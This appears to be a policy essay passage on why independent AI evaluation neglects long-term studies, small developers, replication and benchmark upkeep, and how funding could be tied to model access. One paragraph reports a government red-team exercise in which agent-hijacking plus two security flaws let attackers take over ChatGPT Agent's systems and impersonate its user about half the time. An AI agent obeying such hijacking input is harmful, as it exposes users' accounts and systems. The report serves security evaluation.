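Long-term studies of how people use AI are the clearest gap. Evaluators know that their short tests may not predict what happens elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Following people for a year would help, but the model they use can change in that time. OpenAI changed the model behind "chat-latest" three times between June and October 2026, so a study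 that began in May would have covered a mixture of models, most of them replaced before it ended. The findings would still be some evidence of how chatbots affect people, but a developer could dismiss them as out of date.

Small developers and less widely used languages are unattractive to evaluators for a different reason. A researcher who tests a famous model gets more readers than one who tests a model that only a few Kenyan companies use. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders evaluated American models most, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those are the most popular. Laws add to the imbalance by exempting small companies, as Illinois does with its $500 million revenue threshold. These exemptions save small companies money, but a school in Nairobi that buys a local model may have no outside evaluation to read.

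Replicating an evaluation brings little credit, and if the model is unreleased, the developer must also grant permission again. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, using special access with relaxed safety filters. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests. OpenAI could then no longer rerun its own experiment, and other evaluators had never had the same access. A common fund with money set aside for repeats would pay for replication, but evaluators would still need developers to grant them access.

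Old tests also need maintenance. Someone has to correct wrong answers, update the software, replace questions that have leaked into training data, and retire tests that no longer distinguish between models. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a neglected test soon becomes outdated. Suppose a funder has $2 million a year, enough to build one new benchmark, and each finished benchmark costs $200,000 a year to maintain. Once it has five benchmarks, maintaining them takes half its budget. Most funders would rather announce a new benchmark than pay to correct an old one. The audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026 is an exception, but that benchmark is famous and OpenAI supported the work.

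### Joining money to access

Several arrangements already combine money with access, though few of them cover the neglected subjects.

| Arrangement | What it combines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public institute with a developer agreement | Public money and access to unreleased models | Exists in the United States and Britain; voluntary |
| Donor-funded evaluator inside a developer | Donations, internal access and some right to publish | METR has agreed a pilot with OpenAI; Anthropic has discussed others |
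| Public programme with company credits | Public money, free use of models and access | Exists in Britain for biosecurity, not for evaluating the donors |
| Institute that negotiates for outside evaluators | Grants and access on terms the institute has agreed | Proposed |
| Grant that depends on guaranteed access | Money, access, version records and the right to publish | A possible extension of that proposal |
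| Duty to help evaluators of finished products | An evaluator's funding and the model developer's information | Proposed; EU law has a similar duty towards companies that build on a model |

The agreements between developers and public institutes have produced the most so far. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, with public money and early access, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI found two new security flaws. It first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. This is OpenAI's own account, but it includes details that reflect badly on the product.

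The self-funded trials that Anthropic has discussed could give independent evaluators similar access without public money. But only a few organisations can fund their own trials, and a university with a good idea for a wellbeing study probably can't.

Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public institutes negotiate access for outside evaluators. An institute could agree terms with a developer once, and every researcher it funded could then use them. This would save a small university from bargaining alone with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The institute would also see the contracts and could object if a developer tried to limit what a researcher published. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that institutes might temporarily take on evaluators' legal liability, so that the risk doesn't deter newcomers.

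A funder could go further and make access a condition of the grant. Before inviting applications, it would ask developers to sign terms on the level of access, notice of changes to the model, and publication. Each developer would sign for the whole programme, so that it couldn't refuse individual projects it disliked. The funder would pay researchers in stages, starting once their access worked. If a developer later withdrew, the researchers could keep enough money to publish what they had found and explain why they had stopped.

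Developers don't need the money, so a £200,000 grant to a university gives a large AI company hardly any reason to sign an access agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British biosecurity programme credits and access, but a company has more to gain from helping to detect pathogens than from a study that might show its chatbot makes people lonelier.

Customers have more influence over developers than grant-makers do. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that organisations which use AI make independent evaluation part of their purchasing. They also want a law requiring model developers to share information with evaluators of products built on their models. Without such a law, a group of school authorities that spends $10 million a year on chatbots could still require access for evaluators in its next contract. A developer that would ignore a research grant might well agree in order to keep the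 sale. A single school would have little chance of getting the same terms.
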